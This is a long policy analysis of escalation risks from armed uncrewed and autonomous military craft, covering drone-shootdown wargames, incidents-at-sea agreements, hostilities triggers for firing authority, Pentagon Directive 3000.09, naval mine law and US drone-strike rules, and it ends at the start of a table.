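The best experimental evidence comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which divided 28 participants with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis. A fictional country called Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

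None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One participant said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the crewed-aircraft teams chose to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

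Seven teams are too few for precise estimates, although all three crewed-aircraft teams chose strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there was a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three with crewed aircraft. The crewed version of the game also involved deaths, so the game could not separate their effect from that of the aircraft type. Lin-Greenberg addressed this with a survey of 158 American military officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

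Other features of the game may have made restraint easier. The Predator was an old and fairly cheap aircraft, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire it. The players were all on the American side, faced no live opponent and, unlike elected leaders, did not have to answer to an angry public. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps destroying drones, especially when the owner has only a few.

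Real cases also suggest, though less clearly, that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly partly because the jet was its second loss in two months. Crewed losses do not always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

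In the most prominent case, Iran destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. The drone cost about $130 million, but President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone". He wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due to begin, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

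The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war. This is plausible and matches Trump's explanation, but the loss of an uncrewed aircraft had still brought the United States within minutes of a strike that could have killed many people. The expected Iranian deaths seem to have mattered as much as the absence of a crew.

Shugart sees uncrewed systems as a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, the series of steps between a minor dispute and all-out war. A government can send a drone to show resolve, and its rival can destroy the drone, without either taking the larger step of killing someone. If Shugart is right, a rule that kept every uncrewed vessel out of a disputed area could make escalation more likely, because navies might send crewed ships instead.

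Being able to attack a drone instead of a crewed system can also make states more willing to start a confrontation. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down drones when they expected little retaliation. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Whether this is safer overall depends on how often small confrontations escalate. This is a concern in the western Pacific, where, according to Shugart, both navies would gain a great deal from striking first and might escalate quickly if they believed an attack had begun.

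### Machines that shoot

All of this evidence concerns what happens when people destroy a machine. The aircraft in the wargames and the Global Hawk were unarmed and remotely controlled, and the restraint came from the owner, who had lost only equipment. If an autonomous vessel kills the crew of a foreign cutter, the government deciding whether to retaliate will have lost sailors, which puts it in a position closer to that of the three teams that chose strikes.

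A state whose people are killed might react differently to a machine's shot than to a human's. Its leaders could accept an explanation that the software had failed, particularly if the owner apologised and withdrew its other vessels. They could also be angrier that a rival had let a machine kill their people, or suspect that the owner was using the software as an excuse.

Automatic return fire could also remove the opportunity for restraint that makes drones seem stabilising. If the Global Hawk had carried missiles and followed a shoot-second rule, it might have attacked the Iranian battery before Trump heard about the incident. Iranian soldiers could then have died in response to the loss of a drone, the outcome Trump said he wanted to avoid. The threat of return fire might have deterred Iran from shooting, but the wargames did not test this. Researchers would need to arm the drone, tell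 the opposing players that it will fire back, and see how they respond when it kills someone.

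## Agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Rival forces can agree in advance which manoeuvres to avoid and how to signal to each other, so that people and machines less often have to judge whether an approaching craft is attacking. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement and its successors assume that both sides' craft have people aboard, so states would have to rewrite parts of these agreements to cover uncrewed systems.

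### The 1972 agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships or pretended to attack them. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed while attempting another close pass of the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone aboard the bomber (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

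The agreement requires ships to obey the collision rules and stay well clear of each other. They may not hinder the other side's formations or get in the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights at the other side's bridge. Aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

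Ships that manoeuvre near each other use standard international signals to announce what they are doing. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on reports of incidents, and delegations meet every year to review them.

The agreement rules out some of the behaviour that a captain might mistake for an attack. It doesn't limit the weapons a ship may carry or set rules for when a captain may fire. It would also help software that watches for hostile acts, which would encounter fewer aimed guns and mock bombing runs. But it would restrict machines too, since a drone boat whose gun automatically turned to follow every passing ship would violate it.

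The annual review continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, the United States said Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how officials considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser objected that the meeting existed to deal with such violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow. In 1983, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at these reviews, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

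The setting of the meetings may have helped. Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, notes that naval officers rather than diplomats ran them, in private. The officers could use photographs, charts and logs to show which side was at fault.

### Whether it reduced incidents

Serious incidents exceeded 100 a year in the late 1960s. According to Chai, Lehman counted about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo says the number fell from 100 to 40 within two years of the agreement. Chai's date is more credible because Chai names the official and the specific period. Either way, the number fell by more than half, although the earlier and later counts may use different definitions and do not show how often the fleets met.

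Better relations in the 1970s could also explain the fall, so evidence from tense periods is more useful. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Ten years later, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American fleet commander as saying the interference stopped once the United States complained under the agreement.

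The agreement did not prevent every deliberate confrontation. In 1988, for example, Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea. Still, the record suggests that it helped both navies stop dangerous habits, even when their governments were hostile to each other.

### Where the newer rules leave out uncrewed craft

Russia later made similar agreements with 11 NATO countries, according to The Conversation's *The Black Sea drone incident highlights the loose rules*. In the Pacific, more than 20 countries accepted the non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014, as reported in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. The code gives navies a shared list of English phrases and coloured flares. It advises commanders not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at other ships, and not to shine lights into a bridge or cockpit, according to Naval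 Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*.

The United States and China also adopted a memorandum on air and maritime encounters in 2014 and added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Shugart identifies several parts of these rules that do not work for uncrewed craft.

| Subject | Existing rule | Gap for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | The code and the memorandum apply to warships | Their definitions appear to exclude uncrewed vessels |
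| Communication | Ships and aircraft call each other on agreed frequencies | An uncrewed craft may have no means of answering |
| Lights and lasers | The memorandum discourages shining lights at a bridge or lasers at personnel | It does not protect cameras and other sensors |
| Control links | None in the memorandum | It does not discourage jamming |
| Boarding and salvage | The memorandum requires the owner's consent | An uncrewed vessel may fall outside the definition |
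| Collisions in the air | The 2015 supplement covers encounters between military aircraft | It is ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft and gives little guidance for when two of them meet |

The communication gap could cause trouble even when nobody means harm, because a captain who warns an approaching craft by radio and hears nothing cannot tell whether it is ignoring the call, never received it or cannot reply.

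The lack of rules on sensors and control links is more serious, because interference with an armed craft could lead to a mistaken shot. Diplomats could draw on wording from older agreements. Some later agreements based on the 1972 model forbid using lasers in ways that damage equipment, according to the European Leadership Network. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities prohibits interfering with command and control networks in ways that could harm personnel or damage equipment (United Nations, 1990). However, jamming that cuts off a drone for ten minutes may not damage anything, so a new rule would also have to cover temporary interference.

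### The Black Sea collision

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone on a surveillance flight in international airspace over the Black Sea. One of the fighters hit the drone's propeller, and American operators had to bring the drone down in the sea, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The US commander said the collision nearly made the fighter crash too.

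Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone and blamed "abrupt maneuvering". It also said the drone had entered airspace that Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine, according to JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) calls the collision the first physical contact between Russian and U.S. forces since Russia launched its full-scale invasion.

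Shugart argues that the Russian pilots' conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The agreement's text largely supports this. Article I defines aircraft as manned military craft, which excludes the drone. If the American account is accurate, a pilot who repeatedly flew in front of a crewed aircraft and then hit it would have failed to use "the greatest caution and prudence". Dumping fuel is less clearly a violation in itself, because the rule against dropping objects seems to protect ships, not other aircraft (Grid, 2023).

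A broader definition might not have prevented the collision. Shugart's longer report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), judges that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented it, because a state can break an agreement if it wants to. If the agreement had covered drones, the United States could at least have cited a specific rule and raised the collision at the next annual review. The two navies still held that review in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). But in 2022 Winkler warned that the strain of the war in Ukraine could justify withdrawing from such agreements.

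### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and Horowitz renewed the idea in 2026. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other countries' forces. These rules could help a government work out whether a craft's strange manoeuvre was deliberate or a malfunction.

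The 1972 agreement would be difficult to turn into software because, as Chai observes, it relies on good judgement and general principles rather than exact details. Two navies could program "caution and prudence" differently, and each could sincerely believe its drones complied. Chai suggests fixed minimum distances for sensitive waters. A machine can follow such a rule precisely and a rival can measure compliance, but the rival can also exploit the rule by waiting just outside the limit.

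Autonomy would also affect how governments deal with violations. Chai mentions the view that "peppery ship captains", rather than political leaders, cause some incidents. A government can blame a reckless captain, but would find it harder to disown a manoeuvre that every drone with the same software might repeat. But a navy that accepts a complaint could correct a whole fleet's behaviour with one update.

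Shugart describes three routes to new rules:

- **Unilateral declaration.** The United States could announce that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 US–China rules and the Pacific code to uncrewed craft. Allies and partners such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines could make similar declarations. This would not require China's agreement, but might make China suspicious of American motives.
- **Minimal amendment.** The United States and China could add a few provisions to extend their current agreements to uncrewed craft. Both would follow existing international guidance as far as practicable until new rules were ready.
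- **New agreement.** The two countries could agree on radio frequencies for uncrewed craft and promise not to blind their sensors or interfere with their control links. They could also ban nuclear weapons on these craft and allow either military to announce areas where they must be unarmed during a crisis.

CNAS recommends pursuing these in order, starting with the declaration. Each would let a government suspend the rules at any time, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. This makes the commitments easier to accept, but weaker when a government is most tempted to abandon them.

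The third route would also include a way to signal that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and nobody controls it effectively. In the reef case, the cutter's captain would know from such a signal that the armed vessel was not deliberately ignoring orders to leave. The vessel would have to send the signal automatically, because jamming had cut its link to shore. Lights would be more reliable than radio under jamming, but the captain could see them only from nearby.

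Owners might not want to use the signal, because it would reveal to a rival that the vessel is easy to seize. A government could also misuse it to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The signal would be more reassuring if it also meant that the vessel's gun was locked, but the cutter's captain would have no way to check.

### What happens in a crisis

CNAS tested the options in a tabletop exercise, in which players work through a hypothetical crisis. According to Shugart, the results indicated that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. One or both sides may set the rules aside to pressure the other with uncrewed craft without risking lives.

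This is a serious weakness, since a crisis is when an unintended shot is most likely to start a war. The calm encounters of 1973 show that navies can keep to rules in a crisis, but neither navy then had expendable uncrewed craft. Participants in an exercise risk nothing by abandoning a rule, so the result is weak evidence of how often real governments would do so. Shugart argues that the rules would still be worthwhile if they prevented an incident that would have started a crisis.

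### The Chinese record

The strongest reason for doubt is that existing rules have not stopped dangerous encounters between the United States and China. CNAS cites cases in 2018 and 2023 in which Chinese warships came dangerously close to American ones, despite the 2014 memorandum. Shugart believes that China deliberately increases the perceived risk to discourage American operations nearby. If so, better rules would not solve the problem.

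Pedrozo opposed a US–China version of the 1972 agreement partly because the two governments disagree about what foreign militaries may do in waters near China's coast. Pedrozo also objected that most harassment came from civilian agencies and private vessels, which an agreement between navies would not cover. In 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo further argued that the ordinary collision rules were sufficient, but this is less convincing for uncrewed craft because those rules need revision too.

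The 1972 agreement covers crewed naval forces on and over the high seas, so the same terms would not apply to the uncrewed vessel and the coastguard cutter in the reef case. For the Taiwan Strait, Chai suggests covering all government vessels and applying the rules in disputed waters without affecting either side's claims. An agreement on autonomous craft would need similar provisions to cover the reef case.

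Supporters can reply that these measures are mainly meant to prevent accidents, and that an agreement can reduce incidents without ending deliberate harassment. The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 rules, yet the total number of incidents fell. CNAS argues that violations show an agreement's limits but do not necessarily make it useless.

However, the comparison with the US–Soviet agreement depends on its annual review, where officers got specific practices changed. One of the US–China memorandums also provides for a yearly assessment of incidents, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*. But regular contact has been harder to maintain. American and Chinese military leaders spoke in December 2023 for the first time in over a year. Shugart wrote in 2024 that Beijing seems to treat military communication as a reward for American behaviour it considers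 less hostile, rather than as a tool for managing tension. Extending the rules to drones would clarify what counts as a violation, but without regular meetings, it would not give either navy a reliable way to get the other to stop.

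## Authority to fire that begins only with hostilities

Agreements on encounters regulate how ships and aircraft behave, but they leave the weapons aboard ready to fire. A hostilities trigger would restrict the weapon by withholding its authority to fire on its own until a set condition is met. An armed drone boat could patrol for months with its gun under an operator's control and become an autonomous weapon only once fighting began. The main difficulty is defining when fighting has begun and choosing who decides that it has.

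### Four versions of the trigger

Authority to fire could begin with a legal state of armed conflict, a political declaration, an order from a named commander, or an event that the weapon detects by itself.

| Trigger | Who decides | Rough speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal state of armed conflict | Government lawyers, and perhaps a court years later | Hours or days | Governments disagree about whether a clash qualifies |
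| Political declaration | A head of government or legislature | Hours or longer | Leaders avoid declaring, or the declaration alarms the rival |
| Order from a named commander | An officer with authority from the government | Minutes | The officer is misinformed, or jamming blocks the order |
| Event the machine detects | Whoever set the software's criteria in advance | Seconds or less | A false or misread signal activates the weapon |

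A formal declaration of war would be the clearest trigger, but states rarely issue one. The US Congress last declared war in 1942, and Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands in 1982 without declaring it. To be usable, the restriction would have to rely on a less formal announcement by a head of government, much as American presidents have redesignated conflict areas to change the rules for drone strikes.

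A commander's order is quicker and can stay secret. Authorizing too many officers to give it means one nervous officer can activate the weapons, but if only one is authorized, the weapons stay locked when that officer is dead or out of contact. In the United States, the manufacturer could not keep a veto, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

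The shoot-second posture is a narrow kind of machine-detected trigger, because the machine may fire only after an attack. A broader version would let one detected attack activate every boat in a network against any enemy ship, so a single false alarm could spread through a fleet. A rival might also cause the false alarm. Gallego warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke an incident that makes the United States lose access to foreign bases or airspace. Losing the communications link would be an especially bad trigger, since a storm or a broken antenna can cause it as easily as an attack can.

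### When an armed conflict legally begins

The usual legal test for an armed conflict comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for war crimes. In 1995, the tribunal's appeals chamber held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Fighting that involves an organised armed group, such as a rebel army, counts only if it amounts to "protracted armed violence".

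For conflicts between states, the test sets no minimum number of deaths or days of fighting, and neither government has to declare war or admit that one exists. Some lawyers think this threshold is too low. A committee of the International Law Association concluded in 2010 that every armed conflict requires fighting of some intensity between organised forces.

The threshold for an armed conflict is too low to be a good trigger for authority to fire. One exchange of fire between a frigate and a patrol boat could meet it, so autonomous weapons would become active while both governments might still want to treat the shots as an isolated incident. The weapons could also become active before either state had a right to act in self-defence, because a minor exchange of fire may not amount to an armed attack. The existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, but does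 not make it lawful to start or continue fighting.

Grey-zone tactics, which states choose because they fall short of open war, make the threshold harder to apply. A coastguard that rams a boat or fires water cannon is using force, but its government will probably call this law enforcement. Governments may not say that a war has begun even after a deadly clash. At least 24 soldiers died in the 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops, and neither government treated it as the start of a war. Russia and Turkey didn't treat the 2015 shootdown of the Russian jet that way either.

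The Red Cross's 2016 commentary on the first Geneva Convention excludes force used by mistake from what counts as an armed conflict. A mistaken shot by an autonomous boat might therefore not start one, but the other side would have to learn that the shot was a mistake before activating its own weapons.

### Weapons control orders

Air defence forces already raise and lower engagement authority without first settling whether a war exists. They use three weapons control orders:

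- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or when a superior orders them to.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

A senior air defence commander usually sets the order and can choose a different one for each type of target, such as "free" for missiles and "tight" for aircraft. A hostilities trigger could work the same way. In a crisis, a drone boat might be authorized to shoot down missiles while a person kept control of any fire at ships. "Free" would be reckless near a disputed reef, where most vessels the software could not identify as friendly might be fishing boats.

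Weapons control orders would need rewriting for machines, because even "hold", the most restrictive, leaves a unit free to defend itself. On a crewed ship, the captain judges whether an attack is under way. If software on an uncrewed vessel were given the same exception, the vessel could open fire under "hold" without a person making that judgment.

Loss of contact creates a similar gap. In American air defence, "autonomous operation" has long meant that a unit has lost all communication with higher command and its own commander takes full responsibility for firing. A drone boat has no commander aboard to take that responsibility. Automatic modes in missile defences are a separate matter, since they determine how a battery fires once it has permission.

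### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not tie the authority to fire to the start of hostilities. Its main safeguard is that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

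The reviewers check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that tests include enemy countermeasures. The Department of Defense requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. Moving a boat from a wartime mission to a peacetime patrol might count as a substantial change, though this is not explicit in the directive.

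One exemption could apply to the vessel in the reef case. Since 2023, an operator-supervised weapon has needed no senior review if it defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against "materiel targets". The 2012 version exempted lethal supervised weapons only when they defended crewed platforms and installations against sudden or massed attacks. Materiel means military equipment, which the Pentagon's dictionary has traditionally defined to include ships. The exemption might therefore cover a supervised gun that fires on a foreign patrol ship with sailors aboard.

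The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver in a crisis, and CNAS argues that the pressure to field poorly tested systems has historically been greatest just before and during wars. Little about the review is public. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

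The 2012 version of the rule required engagements to stay within the intended time, and the Pentagon added the intended area in 2023. Neither version sets a maximum or prevents a commander from choosing a time before war has begun.

The rule on lost communications has changed more. In 2012, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be incapable of choosing new targets when their link failed. The 2023 version dropped that requirement. Such a weapon, if designed to choose its own targets after losing its link, now counts as having an autonomous mode, which officials can approve, generally after senior review.

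The current version treats jamming as a possible cause of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences. But it defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not specifically require a supervised gun to lock when its supervisor loses contact.

The directive does not separate peacetime from war either. Operators must follow the rules of engagement, and reviewers check that the system allows them to do so. An American commander can use those rules to withhold authority to fire until hostilities begin, and a later commander can remove that restriction without changing the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks of autonomous weapons, though the group's concerns extend well beyond accidental war.

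The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. The White House memorandum's deadline for an update passed on 3 September 2026, and no public replacement appears to have followed by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex. If that annex limits when machines may fire, it might restrain American forces, but it could not reassure rivals who have not seen it.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make the senior review a legal requirement. It would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often autonomous weapons come close to firing wrongly. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Arms Control Today describes no provision in either bill that would keep autonomous weapons locked until hostilities begin.

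### Naval mines

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. After a navy lays a mine, a sensor determines when it explodes, and the people who laid it do not know which ship will set it off. States have argued for more than a century about when a mine may be armed.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 followed the Russo-Japanese War, in which drifting mines sank neutral merchant ships. It requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, and an anchored mine to become harmless if it breaks loose. States must also take precautions to protect peaceful shipping and, when the war ends, do their best to remove the mines they laid.

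The convention governs war, but the International Court of Justice considered mines in peacetime in its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. Three years earlier, two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors had died. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn approaching ships. The court based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which it called "even more exacting in peace than in war".

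The U.S. Marine Corps handbook distinguishes armed mines, which are ready to explode when their sensors detect a suitable target, from controlled mines, which cannot explode until they receive an arming order. That requirement makes controlled mines a close precedent for weapons that gain authority to fire only when hostilities begin.

Under the handbook, a state may lay both armed and controlled mines in its own territorial sea in peacetime when national security requires it. It must announce armed mines and remove them once the threat ends. Beyond any state's territorial sea, it may lay controlled mines if they do not interfere unreasonably with other uses of the sea. It may not lay armed mines there before an armed conflict, except under the most demanding requirements of self-defence. Even then, it must give notice and keep forces nearby to warn approaching ships. It may not lay either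 kind of mine in another state's territorial sea without that state's consent.

Applying these rules to drone boats would let a state station a locked weapon in many places where a live one would be unacceptable. The rules also suggest a safe default for when no signal arrives, since a controlled mine stays inactive until its owner sends the command to arm it.

The comparison with mines is limited because a patrol vessel moves, while a mine usually stays where a navy laid it, so mariners can mark the danger area on a chart. The vessel is easier to see, but its appearance does not reveal whether its gun is locked. It can also respond to another ship's conduct, whereas most mines respond only to a ship's presence. The law of mines therefore supports warnings and arming orders, but is little help in judging how well software can distinguish an attack from harassment.

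The mine rules have a mixed record. The 1907 convention covers automatic contact mines, so its wording did not fit the magnetic mines that navies used in the Second World War. A rule that withholds authority to fire until hostilities begin could become outdated in the same way if it covered only one kind of software. States have also ignored the duty to warn. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaraguan waters without notifying shipping.

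### A two-hour authority at the reef

Suppose tension at the disputed reef has risen, and at noon a named commander authorises the uncrewed vessel to fire without an operator. The authority expires after two hours unless the commander renews it. At 12:20, the foreign cutter approaches and jamming cuts the link. The gun can now fire unsupervised for another 100 minutes. If the jamming had started at 13:50, the gun would have locked after ten minutes.

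Frequent renewal makes this exposure longer. If the commander renews a two-hour order only when it expires, jamming that begins at a random moment leaves the gun active for 60 minutes on average. If the commander renews it for a full two hours every 15 minutes, the average is about 113 minutes. When the commander renews a *T*-minute order every *r* minutes, the gun stays active for an average of *T* − *r*/2 minutes after contact ends.

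The 1907 convention uses a better starting point for the time limit, the moment when people lose control. A vessel could likewise lock its gun ten minutes after the link fails, even if more of the two hours remains. This would allow for brief interruptions while limiting how long the vessel could act on old orders. The vessel would also need a reliable internal clock, because false satellite signals can give equipment the wrong time.

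Expiry matters most when the political situation changes. If the two governments agree at 12:30 to pull back, the jammed vessel cannot be told. It could fire on the cutter as late as 13:59 under the original rule, but only until 12:30 under the ten-minute rule. The ICRC argues that, in war, commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of use, allowing for foreseeable changes. Commanders can make that judgement more easily for a ten-minute period than for a two-hour one.

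The rival can exploit either rule by jamming the link, waiting until the gun locks and then towing the vessel away. The owner could reduce this risk by keeping a crewed ship within signalling range. The expiry rule also leaves open whether the noon order was justified. A confrontation with a coastguard cutter is weak grounds for the order, because an operator can control the gun while the link works and nobody aboard needs protection if the link fails.

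### Too early or too late

A government that activates its weapons too early accepts a risk that grows with the size of its fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing wrongly in any two-hour period. If these errors are independent, a fleet of 100 boats has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shot in a day. If the boats share a software flaw, errors may be less frequent but involve many boats at once.

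Activating the weapons too late can also be disastrous. An enemy planning a surprise attack would probably begin by jamming communications, so the order to activate might never arrive. That gives commanders a reason to send it early, which the trigger is supposed to prevent. CNAS describes a related fear that combat will become too fast for people to control, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". If one side expects the other to hand decisions to machines, it may feel forced to do the same.

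The case for early activation is strongest for weapons that protect people, so defenses against missiles should be activated earlier than weapons that attack ships. Several independent communication routes would also let a commander wait longer before activating a weapon, although a capable enemy could attack those routes too.

### Activation as a threatening signal

Another objection is that activating this authority may look like preparation for an attack. In July 1914, Russia's general mobilisation led Germany to issue an ultimatum the next day and declare war the day after that. A public announcement that thousands of drones may now fire autonomously could put similar pressure on a rival, especially if it believed it had to strike before losing its own forces.

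This objection applies most to a political declaration, which is useful as a trigger because others can see it. A secret order would not provoke the same reaction unless the rival discovered it, but secrecy would also leave the rival unsure whether the weapons were still locked. Activation also commits a government less firmly than the 1914 comparison suggests. Mobilisation moved whole armies by rail and was hard to reverse, while a commander can lock a gun within seconds if the link works.

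Leaving autonomous weapons permanently active would avoid a sudden change, and rivals might get used to their being active, but the risk of a mistaken shot would continue through every crisis. A government could instead activate the weapons in steps, beginning with missile defence, and announce in advance when the authority to fire would expire. Its leaders could then let that authority lapse without ordering a retreat, though the rival would still have to trust their statement that the weapons were locked.

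## American drone strike rules outside areas of active hostilities

From 2013, the United States set stricter rules for counterterrorism strikes in some countries than in others. People decided on these strikes and carried out many of them with remotely piloted drones, so the strikes provide only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. But the rules are a rare case of a government making its authority to kill depend on location, and they lasted long enough to show how such a limit works over time.

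### What counted as an area of active hostilities

An "area of active hostilities" was a place where American forces could strike terrorist targets under the ordinary law of armed conflict, without the extra conditions they had to meet elsewhere abroad. The published 2013 rules use the term without defining it. In 2016, the Obama administration explained that officials considered the size of the terrorist threat, the intensity of American operations and the need to protect American forces, as well as whether an armed conflict legally existed. By the end of that year, the administration had applied the label to Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and parts of Libya.

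The extra conditions were a policy choice. The United States considered itself at war with al-Qaeda in Yemen as well as in Afghanistan, so in its view the law of armed conflict applied in both. That law permits attacks that cause proportionate civilian harm, but the 2013 rules normally prohibited such attacks outside areas of active hostilities.

The 2013 rules did not restrict self-defence. In October 2016, American forces struck radar sites in Houthi-held Yemen that had been involved in a missile launch against American warships. The rules did not apply to this strike, even though Yemen was not an area of active hostilities. An autonomy-restricted zone with a self-defence exception would have the same gap as a "weapons hold" order given to a machine, which would still allow the machine to fire in self-defence.

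### Four sets of rules

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials also had to conclude that they could not capture the target, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. The document does not give a percentage for near certainty.

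The president approved each operational plan, which had to specify how long the authority would last. The head of the agency proposing a strike could then approve a named target if senior officials from the other agencies all agreed and the president knew of the decision. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. The agency had to report on each strike within 48 hours. The president could also authorise a strike that did not meet the standards.

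The Trump administration replaced these rules in October 2017. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) applied to counterterrorism strikes anywhere abroad. It still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but the individual target no longer had to pose an imminent threat if the target's group was fighting the United States or posed such a threat. Agencies proposed "operating principles" for a whole campaign, and Gulf News reports that field commanders could then decide on attacks that fitted them. The rules also allowed exceptions, including to the near-certainty standard.

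The Biden administration suspended the 2017 rules and replaced them in 2022. The new *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* restored the distinction between areas of active hostilities and other places. Only the president could designate an area of active hostilities, and he had to inform the agencies in writing. He also had to approve each named target. The rules exempted Iraq and Syria. Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* predicted little change to American operations in Somalia.

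At a meeting with US Africa Command leaders in February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the rules again. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported the directive, citing anonymous officials, and Hegseth reposted the story with the word "Correct". The officials said the directive gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. It was unclear whether other regional commands had received it.

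| Rules | Standard of certainty | Who approved strikes | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
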